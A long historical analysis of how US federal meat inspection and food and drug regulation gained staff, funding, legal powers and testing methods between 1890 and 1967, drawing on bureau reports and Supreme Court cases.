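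If this is right, scandal is still a good explanation of when politicians act, but a much poorer one of whether anyone inspects the food afterwards. The American votes, the British law of 1860 and the German local rules all came soon after an alarm. But although Britain passed its law within two years of the Bradford poisonings, it appointed hardly any analysts over the next ten.

Trade interests explain less than Libecap's early work suggested, but they clearly mattered. They account almost completely for the American law of 1891, and they account for the steady votes of the whiskey states. They also help explain the concessions governments made to sellers, such as the British warranty defence. But they can't explain why three countries with such different trades all ended up with inspectors.

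The explanation that credits officials needs the most revision. In all three countries, people who could detect the problem were at work before the law that dealt with it, and in Germany their discovery made it possible to recognize the outbreaks. But Hassall worked for a journal and Zenker for a hospital, so ambition for a larger bureau, which Coppin and High saw in Wiley, cannot have been essential. Expertise was essential, and so was somebody with the authority and the wish to use it every day. Britain had the expertise in 1851 but no such person until 1872.

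## How long it took to build staff and budgets

On 30 June 1906, when Roosevelt signed the new meat law, the Bureau of Animal Industry had about 760 people inspecting at 163 establishments in 58 cities. Two years later it had 2,280 people at 787 establishments in 211 cities, and it had done nearly all of the hiring by the end of 1906. The Bureau of Chemistry, which had to enforce the food and drug law signed the same day, had no inspectors at the time and 45 in 1914.

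Fiscal 1906, which ended on 30 June, covered the last twelve months under the old meat laws, so its figures are the best measure of what existed before the scandal could change anything.

### Fifteen years to reach 163 plants

Inspection reached 22 slaughterhouses in its first year, and 46 in 17 cities by 1894. In its report for that year, the Bureau of Animal Industry blamed the slow growth on "the difficulty of obtaining competent inspectors" and on the time it took to organise the work in each new place. Salmon (1901) wrote in *The United States Bureau of Animal Industry* that the bureau could not cover the whole country at once because it first had to instruct inspectors and devise a system for managing them.

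Inspection nevertheless grew quickly in the 1890s. By the end of 1900 the bureau was inspecting at 148 slaughterhouses in 45 cities, and the number of animals it examined had risen from 3.8 million in fiscal 1892 to 34.8 million. Excluding the microscopic examination of pork, the cost of inspection fell from nearly five cents an animal in fiscal 1893 to less than two cents in fiscal 1894, which the bureau attributed to larger numbers and better methods.

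Then the expansion almost stopped. The bureau added only 15 establishments between 1900 and 1906, this time because it lacked money. In the *Yearbook of the United States Department of Agriculture* (1907), the Secretary reported that he had turned away many plants that wanted inspection because he could not pay for it. Others that the law covered had avoided inspection, since he could compel it only for the export beef trade. The bureau therefore already had a method that worked and firms asking for inspection in the last years before the scandal, which goes a long way towards explaining why it could grow so fast once Congress provided the money.

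Houck's numbers of establishments, cities and animals for 1906 match the Secretary's report, but his cost figure needs correcting. Houck gave a ceiling of $800,000 a year, while the Secretary reported $852,561.70 for fiscal 1906, including microscopic examination. *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, by Farrington, the bureau's assistant chief, gives $771,661. That figure probably excludes microscopic examination, since it is about $81,000 below the Secretary's, and microscopic examination had cost $88,922 in fiscal 1894.

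The staff figures are harder to reconcile, because Farrington counted 981 employees under the old law and Houck counted about 760. Houck's count fits the budget better. Spending of $771,661 comes to about $1,015 per employee for 760 people and $787 for 981, and in 1894 the bureau paid its lowest-ranked meat staff $720 and its veterinary inspectors $1,200 or more. Farrington may have counted everyone who worked at any time in the year, or included some of the microscopists. After the new law, the staff grew to 2.3 times its earlier size by Farrington's figures and tripled by Houck's.

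### The first year after the law

In the table, the 1894 figures come from the bureau's report for that year, and the 1900 figures come from Salmon. The 1907 figures for establishments, cities and staff come from Farrington, and the rest come from Houck. The last two columns are ratios of these figures.

| Fiscal year | Establishments | Cities | Staff | Veterinarians | Animals (millions) | Staff per establishment | Animals per employee |
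|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year (1891–92) | 22 | – | – | – | 3.8 | – | – |
| 1894 | 46 | 17 | – | – | 12.9 | – | – |
| 1900 | 148 | 45 | – | – | 34.8 | – | – |
| 1906 | 163 | 58 | 760 | 300 | 42.9 | 4.7 | 56,000 |
| 1907 | 708 | 186 | 2,290 | – | 50.9 | 3.2 | 22,000 |
| 1908 | 787 | 211 | 2,280 | 620 | 54.0 | 2.9 | 24,000 |
| 1923 | 867 | 261 | 2,430 | 680 | 73.4 | 2.8 | 30,000 |

Almost all the growth came in the first twelve months. The bureau added 545 establishments in fiscal 1907, compared with 141 in the previous fourteen years. It added only 79 more in fiscal 1908, when its staff did not grow. In his report, written before January 1907, the Secretary already counted about 1,300 new experts. Adding them to Farrington's 981 gives almost exactly his total for the whole year, so the bureau must have hired more than 200 people a month and then stopped.

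The Secretary also wrote that the bureau was inspecting "about 1,000 houses", well above Farrington's figure of 708 for the same fiscal year. The Secretary's figure may have been a loose estimate. If it was accurate, some 300 plants gave up inspection within months, which would slightly support Newman's claim about small packers, though the number of inspected plants was rising again a year later.

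Staff per establishment fell because the new plants were small. The average establishment handled about 263,000 animals in fiscal 1906 and 69,000 in 1908. However, the number of employees per million animals more than doubled. Some of the extra labour went to work the old law had not covered, such as supervising canning and sanitation, so inspectors did not necessarily spend twice as long on each carcass.

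The number of animals per veterinarian is a better guide to the attention each animal got, because veterinarians carried out the examination after slaughter. That number fell from about 143,000 in 1906 to about 87,000 in 1908, or from about 480 animals a day to 290 over a working year of 300 days. Each animal still got very little of a veterinarian's time.

Farrington estimated that butchers still killed about 26 million animals without federal inspection in 1907, not counting those killed on farms. That was about a third of all the animals that packers and butchers killed that year. States and cities were responsible for inspecting the rest but had hardly any staff. In one large eastern city, which he did not name, three inspectors, all former butchers, covered 275 slaughterhouses that killed nearly two million animals a year. In another, the only inspector at the plants without federal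 inspection had been a hotel porter. Farrington was arguing for more local inspection and no doubt picked bad examples, but they suggest that states and cities had little to build on.

### How the bureau hired so fast

The bureau began with several hundred people who already knew the job, and it had been selecting staff by examination for more than a decade. In May 1894 President Cleveland ordered its 69 veterinarians into the classified civil service, which hired by competitive examination. Another order in 1895 added 787 more employees to the classified service, including the laymen who worked under the veterinarians. The bureau held its first examination for veterinarians in June 1894. Half the marks were for meat inspection, and the rest were for pathology, anatomy and physiology. Candidates had to explain, for instance, which diseases an inspector might mistake for tuberculosis because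 of the signs they leave, and how to tell them apart. The Civil Service Commission's examiners were physicians, so from 1901 a veterinarian from the bureau helped to mark the papers.

Those laymen did much of the routine work. "Taggers" marked carcasses that had passed, and "stock examiners" examined live animals in the stockyards and tagged suspicious ones so a veterinarian would recognise them on the killing floor. The bureau had been promoting taggers to stock examiners by examination since 1898. In 1906 it created a new lay position, "meat inspector", also filled by examination. This let the bureau staff hundreds of plants without finding a veterinarian for every post. Veterinarians made up about 39 per cent of the force in 1906 and 27 per cent in 1908.

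In July 1907 the bureau also gave its existing taggers an examination. Those who scored 70 or more became inspector's assistants, and the rest became skilled labourers.

The Secretary's first regulations under the new law took effect on 25 July 1906, only 25 days after Roosevelt signed it. The bureau had been issuing meat inspection rules since 1890, so it was revising an old set, and it replaced the 1906 version with a fuller one in April 1908. Houck became associate chief of the inspection division on 1 July 1906 to help set up the larger service and stayed until the following April, so he was partly judging his own work when he praised it in 1924.

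Inspection also started quickly because the bureau admitted some plants that its officials' survey had found could never meet the sanitary standards it eventually wanted. Officials could have refused those plants inspection, which would have shut them out of interstate trade, but they chose to admit them and press for improvements. According to Farrington, a firm applied on a printed form, an inspector visited, and the bureau wrote to the owner about any alterations it required. Inspection began when the owner had made the changes or given "positive assurances" that he would.

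The number of establishments in 1907 overstates how far the plants had changed. Some were shipping meat with the government's stamp from buildings the government considered inadequate. Houck conceded that progress "often appeared to be somewhat slow". Toilets, washrooms and dressing rooms came first. An order to separate the rooms for edible and inedible products followed, and often meant rebuilding. Equipment that workers could easily keep clean took longer still, because somebody had to design it. Letting the worst plants stay open was probably reasonable, since closing them would have sent some of their trade to local slaughterhouses that nobody inspected. But it meant that during the fast phase the inspection force grew much faster than conditions in the plants improved.

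Hiring so many people in a few months might also have lowered the quality of the work. The best evidence against this is from 1913, when the Secretary of Agriculture asked outside scientists to watch inspectors at several stations and report directly to him. Three did, and their findings were favourable. But the Secretary had chosen the scientists, and the service had had seven years to train its recruits, so the findings are weak evidence about the first winter.

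### The supply of veterinarians

Veterinarians were the only group the bureau could not expand quickly. Their number doubled in two years while the total staff tripled. Any veterinarian hired in 1906 had trained before *The Jungle* came out, so the bureau had to hire from those the colleges had already produced. Many of the colleges were private schools that depended on fees, and Houck wrote that some had incomplete or incompetent faculties and taught courses that were too short.

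The bureau dealt with this after the rush. In February 1908 the Secretary appointed a committee of five leading veterinarians, which visited 21 colleges in less than two months. On its advice, the bureau and the Civil Service Commission admitted candidates to the examination only from colleges that taught for at least three years and 3,200 hours. They soon cut the hours to 3,000, and from 1917 they required four years. Because colleges wanted their graduates to be eligible for federal jobs, the rules affected veterinary education well beyond the bureau. Twelve of the country's 23 full veterinary schools were private in 1918, but only three private schools were left in 1923. Houck thought private schools could not meet the standard while competing with state-funded colleges.

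The full training standard did not come into force until 1917, eleven years after the law. The bureau was able to hire first and raise the entry requirements later because it had people who had been doing the work since the 1890s to supervise the new staff.

### The permanent appropriation

The bureau had lacked money more than anything else. The 1906 Act gave it a permanent appropriation of $3 million, which it would receive every year without a new vote of Congress. That was nearly four times the old ceiling on spending. The sum could easily have been smaller, since the House committee had agreed to $2 million in mid-June, according to *Inspection of Meat* (1906), a summary of a Reuters report in the Evening Post, a New Zealand newspaper. The bureau spent $2,159,474 in fiscal 1907, so $2 million would have been too little in the first year.

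In return, the Act required unusual openness, and each year Congress received a list of everyone the fund paid, with their duties, station and salary. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Number of Persons Employed in Meat Inspection, Their Salaries, Etc* (1918) contains the list for fiscal 1918 and shows how thinly the service had to spread its people to reach small towns. Amarillo, Texas, had a single lay inspector that year, and Arkansas City, Kansas, had one layman and a veterinarian.

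A fixed sum could not last, partly because salaries rose. The same list shows that in November 1917 many junior veterinarians went from $1,400 to $1,500 a year, and many junior lay inspectors from $840 to $960. The number of animals was also rising, so the $3 million came to only 4.1 cents per animal in 1923, compared with about 5.6 cents in 1908.

Houck wrote that the permanent $3 million was no longer enough within a few years of the law, and that Congress had added to it every year since. The total for fiscal 1924 was $3,866,180, so more than a fifth of the budget again depended on a yearly vote. Roosevelt had feared that Congress would vote too little once the public lost interest. Congress did not severely underfund the service in these years, perhaps because the permanent sum left it only the increases to approve. But between 1908 and 1923 the staff grew by only 7 per cent, while the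 number of animals grew by 36 per cent.

The permanent appropriation lasted 29 years. A law of 26 June 1934 repealed it from 1 July 1935, along with the permanent appropriations of other programmes. According to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Authorization of appropriations*, the new wording authorised $3 million a year, plus whatever else enforcement might need. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money, so from then on the whole budget needed an annual vote, as it had before 1906.

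### The food and drug inspectors

The Bureau of Chemistry had chemists and laboratories when the Food and Drugs Act passed, but nobody whose job was to collect evidence. According to Junod (2004), an FDA historian, Harvey Wiley thought state inspectors could gather the samples and his laboratory scientists would "really" enforce the law. Southern congressmen, who disliked federal officials in their states, called the inspection provisions "a Trojan horse with a bellyful of inspectors". The first rules, issued on 17 October 1906, were a compromise that let both federal agents and specially commissioned state officers collect samples. Federal and state food officials had no formal working relationship until about 1913.

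The first civil service examination for food and drug inspectors took place in 1907. The bureau chose 28 people from more than 2,000 applicants, according to the National Library of Medicine. Wiley picked Walter Campbell, a lawyer, as chief inspector over others with high marks. The FDA's *Walter G. Campbell* adds that Campbell had helped enforce Kentucky's food and drug law, so he brought state experience that the federal bureau lacked.

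The bureau had more than 70 applicants for each post, so it cannot have been short of willing candidates. Money was tight, but it was not the only limit. The department's appropriations for fiscal 1907 included $300,000 to enforce the Food and Drugs Act, a tenth of the permanent appropriation for meat inspection. Even at $2,500 a year, the top salary in 1914, 28 inspectors would have cost $70,000 before travel and samples. Most of the money must have gone elsewhere, presumably to the laboratories, which Wiley thought mattered more. Junod reports that Wiley was overheard saying he was "damned if he knew what to do with" the inspectors.

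Seven years later there were still only 45 inspectors for a population of about 90 million. The Civil Service Magazine (1914) called this "a shameful and precarious state of affairs", though it was also advertising the job to its readers. New York, Boston, Chicago and St. Louis had three or four inspectors each, and Buffalo, Louisville and Cincinnati had one each. An inspector spent about five months a year travelling. He visited warehouses, docks and factories, bought samples, copied shipping records to prove that goods had crossed a state line, and testified in court. Occasionally he disguised himself as a labourer to get work in a suspect plant.

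Food inspectors faced looser entry requirements than veterinarians. They could qualify with a degree in medicine, a course in chemistry, or experience working in a food business or as its travelling representative. The bureau could have trained many more inspectors if Congress had funded them. The meat service's staff in 1908 was about fifty times the number of food inspectors in 1914.

Much of that gap came from the meat stamp. Every plant that applied for the stamp needed inspectors, so the packers had a reason to want Congress to pay for them. Makers of other food needed no stamp. Honest manufacturers might regret a shortage of staff at the Bureau of Chemistry, but they could still sell their goods.

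The few inspectors also lacked a method at first. Campbell wrote their first manual, and they began to work alongside the chemists and do more than collect samples. But they investigated individual products as they came across them. In its annual report for 1921, the bureau admitted that it had taken up many problems before studying them enough to settle a policy or present a good case in court. Campbell's remedy was a "Project Plan", under which inspectors investigated a whole industry and the bureau then brought a few carefully chosen cases. The plan came fourteen years after the first inspectors started work, and it mainly served to decide which problems so small a force should leave alone.

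## How long it took to build legal powers

In 1914, a food inspector could buy a can of peas and send it to a federal laboratory, but he could enter the cannery only with the owner's permission. A meat inspector could enter any part of a packing plant, day or night. Both worked for the Agriculture Department under laws that Roosevelt had signed on the same day. Their powers differed partly because by 1906 Congress had seen earlier meat laws fall short, but had never passed a general law on food and drugs.

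### Meat, 1890 to 1906

Under the law of August 1890, inspectors mostly acted on request. According to Houck, they examined salt pork and bacon for export if the importing country required it, or if a buyer, seller or exporter asked for it. They could refuse a certificate for bad pork, but the importing countries ignored the certificates.

The 1891 law added a much stronger power at the ports. Customs officers had to refuse clearance, the permission a ship needs to leave, to any vessel carrying cattle or fresh beef without an inspector's certificate. The Act names only live cattle and fresh beef, though Houck's summary extends the rule to meat in general. The government could keep a ship in port until the exporter had the certificate, without having to take him to court.

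Trade between the states had no such barrier. Anyone who forged or defaced an inspector's mark, or sent a carcass to another state after an inspector had declared it unsound, faced a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. But a packer who shipped meat that no inspector had examined broke neither rule. The Act required the Secretary of Agriculture to have the animals inspected but gave him no way to punish a firm that avoided inspection.

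The 1891 Act also did not require packers to destroy condemned meat or stop them from selling it locally, though it barred them from sending it to another state. The 1895 amendment let the Secretary make rules to control condemned carcasses. The bureau needed such rules by then, and the number of condemned animals kept growing. In fiscal 1906 inspectors condemned 194,151 animals, roughly one in every 220 they examined.

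Houck thought the 1891 and 1895 laws, despite their gaps, gave the bureau ample authority to examine animals. The table shows how the bureau's main powers over meat for the American market changed.

| Power | 1890 | 1891, as amended in 1895 | 1906 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the live animal | Exports only | Required for interstate trade | At the Secretary's discretion |
| Examine the carcass | No | At the Secretary's discretion | Required |
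| Control condemned meat | No | Ban on interstate shipment, then rules for its control | Plant must destroy it for food use in front of an inspector |
| Set sanitary rules | No | No | Yes |
| Supervise processing and labels | No | No | Yes |
| Stop interstate shipment of uninspected meat | No | No | Yes, with a few exemptions |

The power in the last row made the others much easier to enforce. After 1 October 1906, a packer could no longer avoid inspection and keep his interstate trade unless he qualified for an exemption for farmers or retail butchers.

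### Why withholding the mark was stronger than prosecution

If a sausage plant had a filthy room in 1910, an inspector already working in the plant would see it. If the dirty conditions made the meat adulterated, the Secretary of Agriculture had to refuse to let it be labeled "inspected and passed". He could also remove his inspectors from a plant that failed to destroy condemned meat. Both rules are still in the U.S. Code. Either way, no railway could lawfully carry the affected meat to another state. An owner who thought the decision was wrong had to persuade the department or sue it, and he could not ship in the meantime.

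The government had to build its case against the jam factory from outside. An inspector would buy a jar in another state and send it to the Bureau of Chemistry, whose chemists had to find something wrong with the jam itself. The case could go to the district attorney only after a hearing. A convicted maker paid at most $200 for a first offence. For a later one he risked a fine of $300, a year in prison, or both. He could keep selling jam until the case ended, and afterwards if he changed the recipe.

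A packer lost money while waiting for the government's mark, whereas a manufacturer facing a criminal trial benefited from delay. The government also needed much less evidence to withhold a mark than to win a trial. Railways helped enforce the meat law because they broke it themselves if they carried unmarked meat.

An inspection mark is only useful if nobody can fake it, and the U.S. Supreme Court protected the meat inspection mark in *United States v. Lewis* (1914). It held that the ban on altering or destroying inspection tags also applied to people outside the meat business, because the ban was meant to stop anyone from swapping or changing the meat after inspection.

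The department could also decide by regulation, for every plant at once, which diseases made a carcass unfit. Before it issued its full rules in April 1908, it sent the part on diseased animals to seven outside scientists, led by the pathologist William Welch of Johns Hopkins University. They approved the rules almost unchanged and added that several "could be made less stringent" without danger to consumers.

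The power was limited in practice because withdrawing inspectors could ruin a plant and put its workers out of a job. Officials had been slow to withdraw them from the inadequate plants they admitted in 1906 and 1907. The threat is most useful when a firm believes it and complies, so the number of plants that lost inspection would be a poor measure of how much the power achieved.

### The two weapons in the Food and Drugs Act

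The *Federal Food and Drugs Act of 1906* gave the government two ways to enforce it, seizure and criminal prosecution, according to FDA's history of its enforcement work. In a seizure, the government sued the goods instead of their owner, which is why the cases have names like *Seven Cases v. United States*. If the court condemned the goods, it could have them destroyed or sold. The act also let the owner get them back by paying the costs and posting a bond that he would not sell them illegally.

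A seizure could protect people quickly, but only from the packages the marshals found. The same product might be on sale in forty other cities, and the government had to bring a separate action in each district where it wanted to seize the product. The government could also prosecute the firm, but the fines were small enough that a large manufacturer could treat them as a business expense.

The wording of the Act caused even more trouble. For instance, it banned food that contained a substance lowering its "quality or strength", without saying how much water a dealer could leave in a barrel of oysters. The Secretary could settle questions about diseased carcasses by regulation, but he had no such power over questions like this one. Each went to a judge, and often to a jury. It took the government ten years to get Supreme Court answers to the most important ones.

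### False cures and the need to prove fraud

The first of these rulings exempted the false cures that had been a major reason for the Act's passage. A Missouri man named Johnson had shipped a set of medicines, including "Cancerine tablets" and a "Blood Purifier", to Washington, D.C., under the name "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". The government charged him with misbranding, alleging that the medicines could not cure cancer and that he knew it. The trial judge threw out the indictment, and the government appealed.

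In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the trial judge, by six votes to three, that the Act did not cover false claims that a drug cured cancer. The Act applied to labels with any statement about a drug that was "false or misleading in any particular", but Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, read this as covering only false statements about what the drug was. He noted that the Act's specific examples, such as selling an imitation under another product's name, all concerned identity. Sellers could also be guilty without knowing that their labels were wrong, and Holmes thought it natural to hold them responsible for mistakes about ingredients but not for "mistaken praise". He also pointed out that the Act left the initial finding of misbranding to the Bureau of Chemistry, whose chemists could determine what a bottle contained but had no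 special knowledge of whether it cured anything.

The government's lawyers answered some of this well by pointing out that Congress had considered and rejected a substitute bill that left out false claims of cure. They also argued that such claims were the main misbranding problem in the patent medicine trade. Three justices dissented. Law writes in an overview of American food and drug regulation that the Court ruled claims of cure were essentially subjective. Holmes did say that Congress was unlikely to set standards where "opinions are far apart", but the decision rested mainly on the wording of the Act, which Congress was free to change.

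The Act could even help a quack. According to the dissent, Johnson's labels said "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act, June 30, 1906". The phrase came from the clause that protected a shopkeeper if his supplier guaranteed the goods. Many buyers must have thought the government had approved the medicine, though nobody in the government had examined it.

Congress responded within 15 months with the Sherley Amendment of 23 August 1912, which extended misbranding to any "false and fraudulent" statement about a drug's curative effect. Because of the word "and", the government had to prove both that the claim was untrue and that the seller meant to deceive. Selling a worthless tonic was no offence if the seller sincerely believed in it, so a dishonest seller could defend himself by saying that he did.

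The makers of a remedy called Eckman's Alterative challenged the amendment after the government seized some of their stock in December 1912. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *Seven Cases v. United States* (1916) as a proper use of Congress's power over interstate commerce. The Court accepted that a seller could commit fraud by claiming to cure a disease, so the government could win if it had evidence of intent. The government had waited more than three years after the seizure to learn that the law was valid.

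The amendment did not bring the patent medicine trade under control. Law and Libecap blame the burden of proving fraud and the trade's fly-by-night sellers, who could close down and start again elsewhere under another name. They conclude that the industry whose products had aroused the public in 1905 "was never successfully regulated" under the 1906 Act.

### Bleached flour and Coca-Cola

The government had less trouble with intent in food cases, where the main question was how much harm it had to prove. The Act banned food with an added poisonous or otherwise harmful ingredient that "may render such article injurious to health", and lawyers disagreed about almost every part of that rule.

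In 1910 the government seized 625 sacks of flour that the Lexington Mill and Elevator Company of Nebraska had bleached with nitrogen peroxide gas, which left traces of nitrites in the flour. The trial judge told the jury that if the company had added a poisonous substance, the amount did not matter, and the government won. In February 1914 the Supreme Court rejected that reading. It held that the law's words "may render such article injurious to health" applied to the flour as people ate it, so the government had to show that the flour itself might hurt someone.

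The government lost the case, but the Court set a fairly low standard for future ones. The government had to show only that the flour might injure some consumers, including the old, the sick and the very young, not that it had made anybody ill or would harm a healthy adult. In practice, though, inspectors could no longer win by showing that a chemical was present. They needed experts to testify about doses, and the manufacturer could hire experts who disagreed.

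The Coca-Cola case began in October 1909, when the government seized forty barrels and twenty kegs of syrup in Chattanooga, Tennessee, arguing that the caffeine was a harmful added ingredient. The company replied that caffeine was part of the formula, so nobody had "added" it. It also relied on a clause protecting mixtures sold "under their own distinctive names". The trial judge agreed and directed the jury to find for the company.

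The Supreme Court reversed this in May 1916. It held that an ingredient could be "added" even if it had always been in the recipe, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the Act by putting the poison in from the start. The Act's protection for distinctive names did not apply, because it covered only food with no added harmful ingredients. The Court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the caffeine was harmful, but that trial never took place. The company reduced the caffeine, then settled and paid the costs in 1917, eight years after the seizure.

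The ruling closed a potentially very large loophole, and the drink changed. But the government still had no finding that caffeine was harmful, so it could not use the case against another manufacturer's caffeine. Enforcing a rule one product at a time generally has this weakness.

### Amendments for one product at a time

Congress also regulated food piece by piece. From 1906, any weight a manufacturer printed on a package had to be correct, but he could leave it off. An amendment of March 1913 required packages to show the quantity, though the government could not punish violations for the first 18 months. (Law dates this rule to 1919, but that is when Congress extended it to wrapped meat.) In 1923 Congress passed an Act requiring butter to contain at least 80 per cent milk fat. In 1930 it let the Secretary set standards for canned food and make packers label anything below them, but the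 standards did not apply to food in other packaging.

A final amendment in 1934 copied the system that had worked for meat. Under the version Congress enacted, a seafood packer could ask the government to inspect his premises, equipment and methods, and could put an official mark on his product if he met the requirements. Shrimp packers on the Gulf coast used a label saying the FDA had supervised production. Unlike the meat packers, they volunteered for inspection and paid for it.

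### Advice instead of punishment

The seafood label shows how the Bureau of Chemistry, and later the FDA, got results with little power to punish. Law, who studied the agency's enforcement from 1907 to 1938, argues that it succeeded only where it could offer firms something they valued, such as a certificate of quality or technical help improving a product.

A canner whose tins spoiled lost money, and so did the whole trade if customers grew afraid of canned food. He therefore had good reason to listen to a government scientist who could show him how to prevent spoilage. Officials used such advice to help firms improve canned goods, poultry products and food colourings. But advice could not improve a fake cancer cure, because without the false claim the seller had nothing to sell.

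Law's account fits the contrast between food and patent medicines well, but the two also differed in two other ways. After 1912 the government had to prove fraud to stop a false claim of cure, but it never had to prove fraud for adulterated food. Patent medicine firms could also move and change their names more easily than canneries could. It is hard to say how much of the difference came from the help the agency offered. Some of the improvement in canned food would presumably have happened anyway, since the canners benefited from it. The theory still reasonably explains why an agency with so few inspectors had them spend their time advising the firms it regulated.

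Advice also did nothing about a firm that did not know its product was dangerous and had no reason to ask.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the Act of 1938

By 1933 the FDA had concluded that the 1906 Act needed replacing. That June, Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a physician, introduced a replacement bill. The patent medicine industry and its allies in Congress resisted it for five years.

In the autumn of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for bacterial infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, and the mixture killed 107 people. The company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody had tested whether it was safe to drink, and no law required the company to do so.

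The 1906 Act barely covered what the company had done. It banned harmful added ingredients in food and, in a separate clause, in confectionery, but not in medicines. A drug counted as adulterated only if it fell short of the standard in an official reference book or of the strength its seller claimed. Drug labels had to disclose alcohol, opium and a short list of other substances, which did not include diethylene glycol.

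The FDA treated the product as misbranded because pharmacists used "elixir" to mean a preparation containing alcohol, and this one had none. On that basis the agency sent nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to track down the bottles, and recovered most of what Massengill had made. If the company had called the product a "solution", the FDA would have had no legal ground for seizing it. Massengill later paid a fine of $26,100 for misbranding.

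In June 1938, Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which for the first time required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Act defined a new drug as one that qualified experts did not generally recognise as safe for the use on its label. It exempted drugs already on the market under the 1906 Act from the safety requirement if their labels kept making the same claims (U.S. Congress, 1938).

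Under the 1938 Act, a company filed an application with evidence that its drug was safe, and it could start selling the drug after sixty days unless the government objected or asked for more time. If officials were too busy to read the application, the drug went on sale. Law calls this system mandatory approval before sale, which overstates what the Act required.

The Act made several other changes that the FDA had wanted since the 1910s:

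- The government no longer had to prove fraud to stop a false claim of cure on a label.
- Courts could issue injunctions, which ordered a firm to stop instead of fining it afterwards.
- The FDA could regulate cosmetics and medical devices.
- Labels had to give adequate directions for safe use.
- The government could set legal definitions for ordinary foods, as Congress had done for butter.

The Act's new drug rule probably saved more lives than its food definitions, which mainly protected buyers from being cheated. But the definitions gave officials what Wiley had failed to get in 1906, and Gordon (2015), in a student article on the Act, considers them its most notable innovation.

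According to Law, none of the bills Congress considered before the deaths required a company to show that a drug was safe before selling it. If Copeland's bill had passed in 1933, the FDA would have had a better charge against Massengill than the misuse of the word "elixir", but the company could still have released the drug without testing it. The five-year delay in Congress does not explain the deaths by itself, because nobody had yet asked for the power that would have prevented them.

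In 1938 the FDA still lacked several powers. Congress gave control of drug advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, a separate agency, so the FDA could remove a claim from a bottle but not from a magazine advertisement. Manufacturers had to show that new drugs were safe but not that they worked. A 1962 law required proof that they worked, after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused birth deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The law also let the FDA set standards for drug manufacturing and see the companies' records.

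The 1938 Act gave inspectors only a weak right to enter factories. It told them to ask the owner's permission but also made it a crime to refuse them. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that the law did not make clear what conduct was criminal, and it overturned the conviction of a man who had turned inspectors away from his fruit plant. Congress removed the need for permission in 1953, 47 years after meat inspectors gained the right to enter without it.

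### Plants that sold only within one state

The largest gap in the meat inspectors' own powers was over plants that sold all their meat within one state, which were left to local officials. Congress had inferred this limit from the Constitution in 1890.

Legal caution can explain only the first few decades of this gap. In 1942 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could limit even the wheat a farmer grew for his own animals, because such farms together affected interstate trade. After that, Congress could almost certainly have required inspection of local meat plants, but it took another 25 years to do so.

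President Lyndon Johnson signed the Wholesome Meat Act on 15 December 1967, as Upton Sinclair, then 89, watched. The law kept the 1907 provisions as the first part of a new Federal Meat Inspection Act and added a programme of cooperation with the states. The federal government would pay up to half the cost of a state inspection service that was at least equal to its own. A state had two years to create one, or three if it was making progress. If it failed, federal inspectors would take over inspection of its plants.

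This arrangement avoided an old problem. Some states had laws against bad meat but no money to enforce them, and a purely federal system would have had to hire thousands of people at once. It also meant that the gap in the law closed several years before the last uninspected plants disappeared.

### The years from first law to adequate power

How long this took depends on which powers count as adequate. The table counts them as adequate if officials could keep a bad product from buyers without waiting for a court to convict somebody. It also includes the powers to enter factories and to require proof that medicines worked, which officials needed to do this properly. The years run from the first general federal law in each field.

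| Field | First law | Power | Gained | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat crossing a state line | 1890 | Stop any meat an inspector has not passed | 1906 | 16 |
| Meat sold within one state | 1890 | The same, through state or federal inspectors | 1967 | 77 |
| New drugs | 1906 | Keep a drug off the market unless its maker shows it is safe | 1938 | 32 |
| New drugs | 1906 | Require proof that it works | 1962 | 56 |
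| Food and drug factories | 1906 | Enter without the owner's permission | 1953 | 47 |

Most food other than meat does not appear in the table because Congress has never required general approval before sale for it.

Legal powers over meat probably developed faster because the first meat law's failure was hard to ignore. Foreign governments refused the certificates within months, and exporters who were losing money told Congress. The weaknesses of the Food and Drugs Act were easier to tolerate. A family that bought a useless cancer cure might never know that the law had failed to protect them, and the firms that knew most about the law's gaps often profited from them. Congress took only 15 months to act after *Johnson*, but it fixed only the problem in that case and added a requirement to prove fraud, which remained for 26 years.

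## How long it took to build reliable tests

Withholding the government's mark was useful only if inspectors could tell bad meat from good. In 1891 the Bureau of Animal Industry's staff could look at, feel and smell animals and carcasses, and for some export pork they could also examine a sliver of muscle under a microscope. Both methods missed a lot, and better ones took decades to develop.

| Method | Federal use | What it could catch | What it missed |
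|---|---|---|---|
| Sight, touch and smell | From 1891 | Visible disease, decay and dirt | Bacteria on healthy-looking meat |
| Microscope, for export pork | 1891 to 1906 | Trichinae in the sample | Trichinae elsewhere in the carcass |
| Tuberculin, for live cattle | Supplied to states by 1894, national campaign from 1917 | Tuberculosis in cattle that looked well | Cattle that dealers had doctored |
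| Feeding trials of preservatives | From 1902 | Illness within weeks | Rare or slow harm |
| Heat, cold or curing, for pork eaten uncooked | From about 1916 | Needs no test, because it kills trichinae | Fresh pork |
| Bacterial sampling | Rules of 1996 | Plants with too much contamination | Most individual carcasses |

### The microscope

Salmon recalled that when the bureau began looking for trichinae in export pork, it had neither the equipment nor trained staff. Its officials thought the German microscopes too clumsy for fast work, so they chose an American type and added a grooved stage so the examiner would see every part of the sample. Staff cut small pieces of muscle, usually from the carcass at slaughter, and squeezed them between glass plates until light could pass through. The examiner then searched them for worms. If he found any, the pork could not get the certificate that Germany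 and several other countries required.

The Bureau of Animal Industry reported that in fiscal 1894 its staff examined samples from 1,372,410 carcasses or pieces of meat, at about six and a half cents each. Ordinary inspection cost less than two cents an animal. Sometimes a packer got a rush order for inspected pork when he had only cured meat in stock, and the staff had to examine it piece by piece. Each piece cost as much to examine as a whole carcass, and often more because curing had hardened the muscle.

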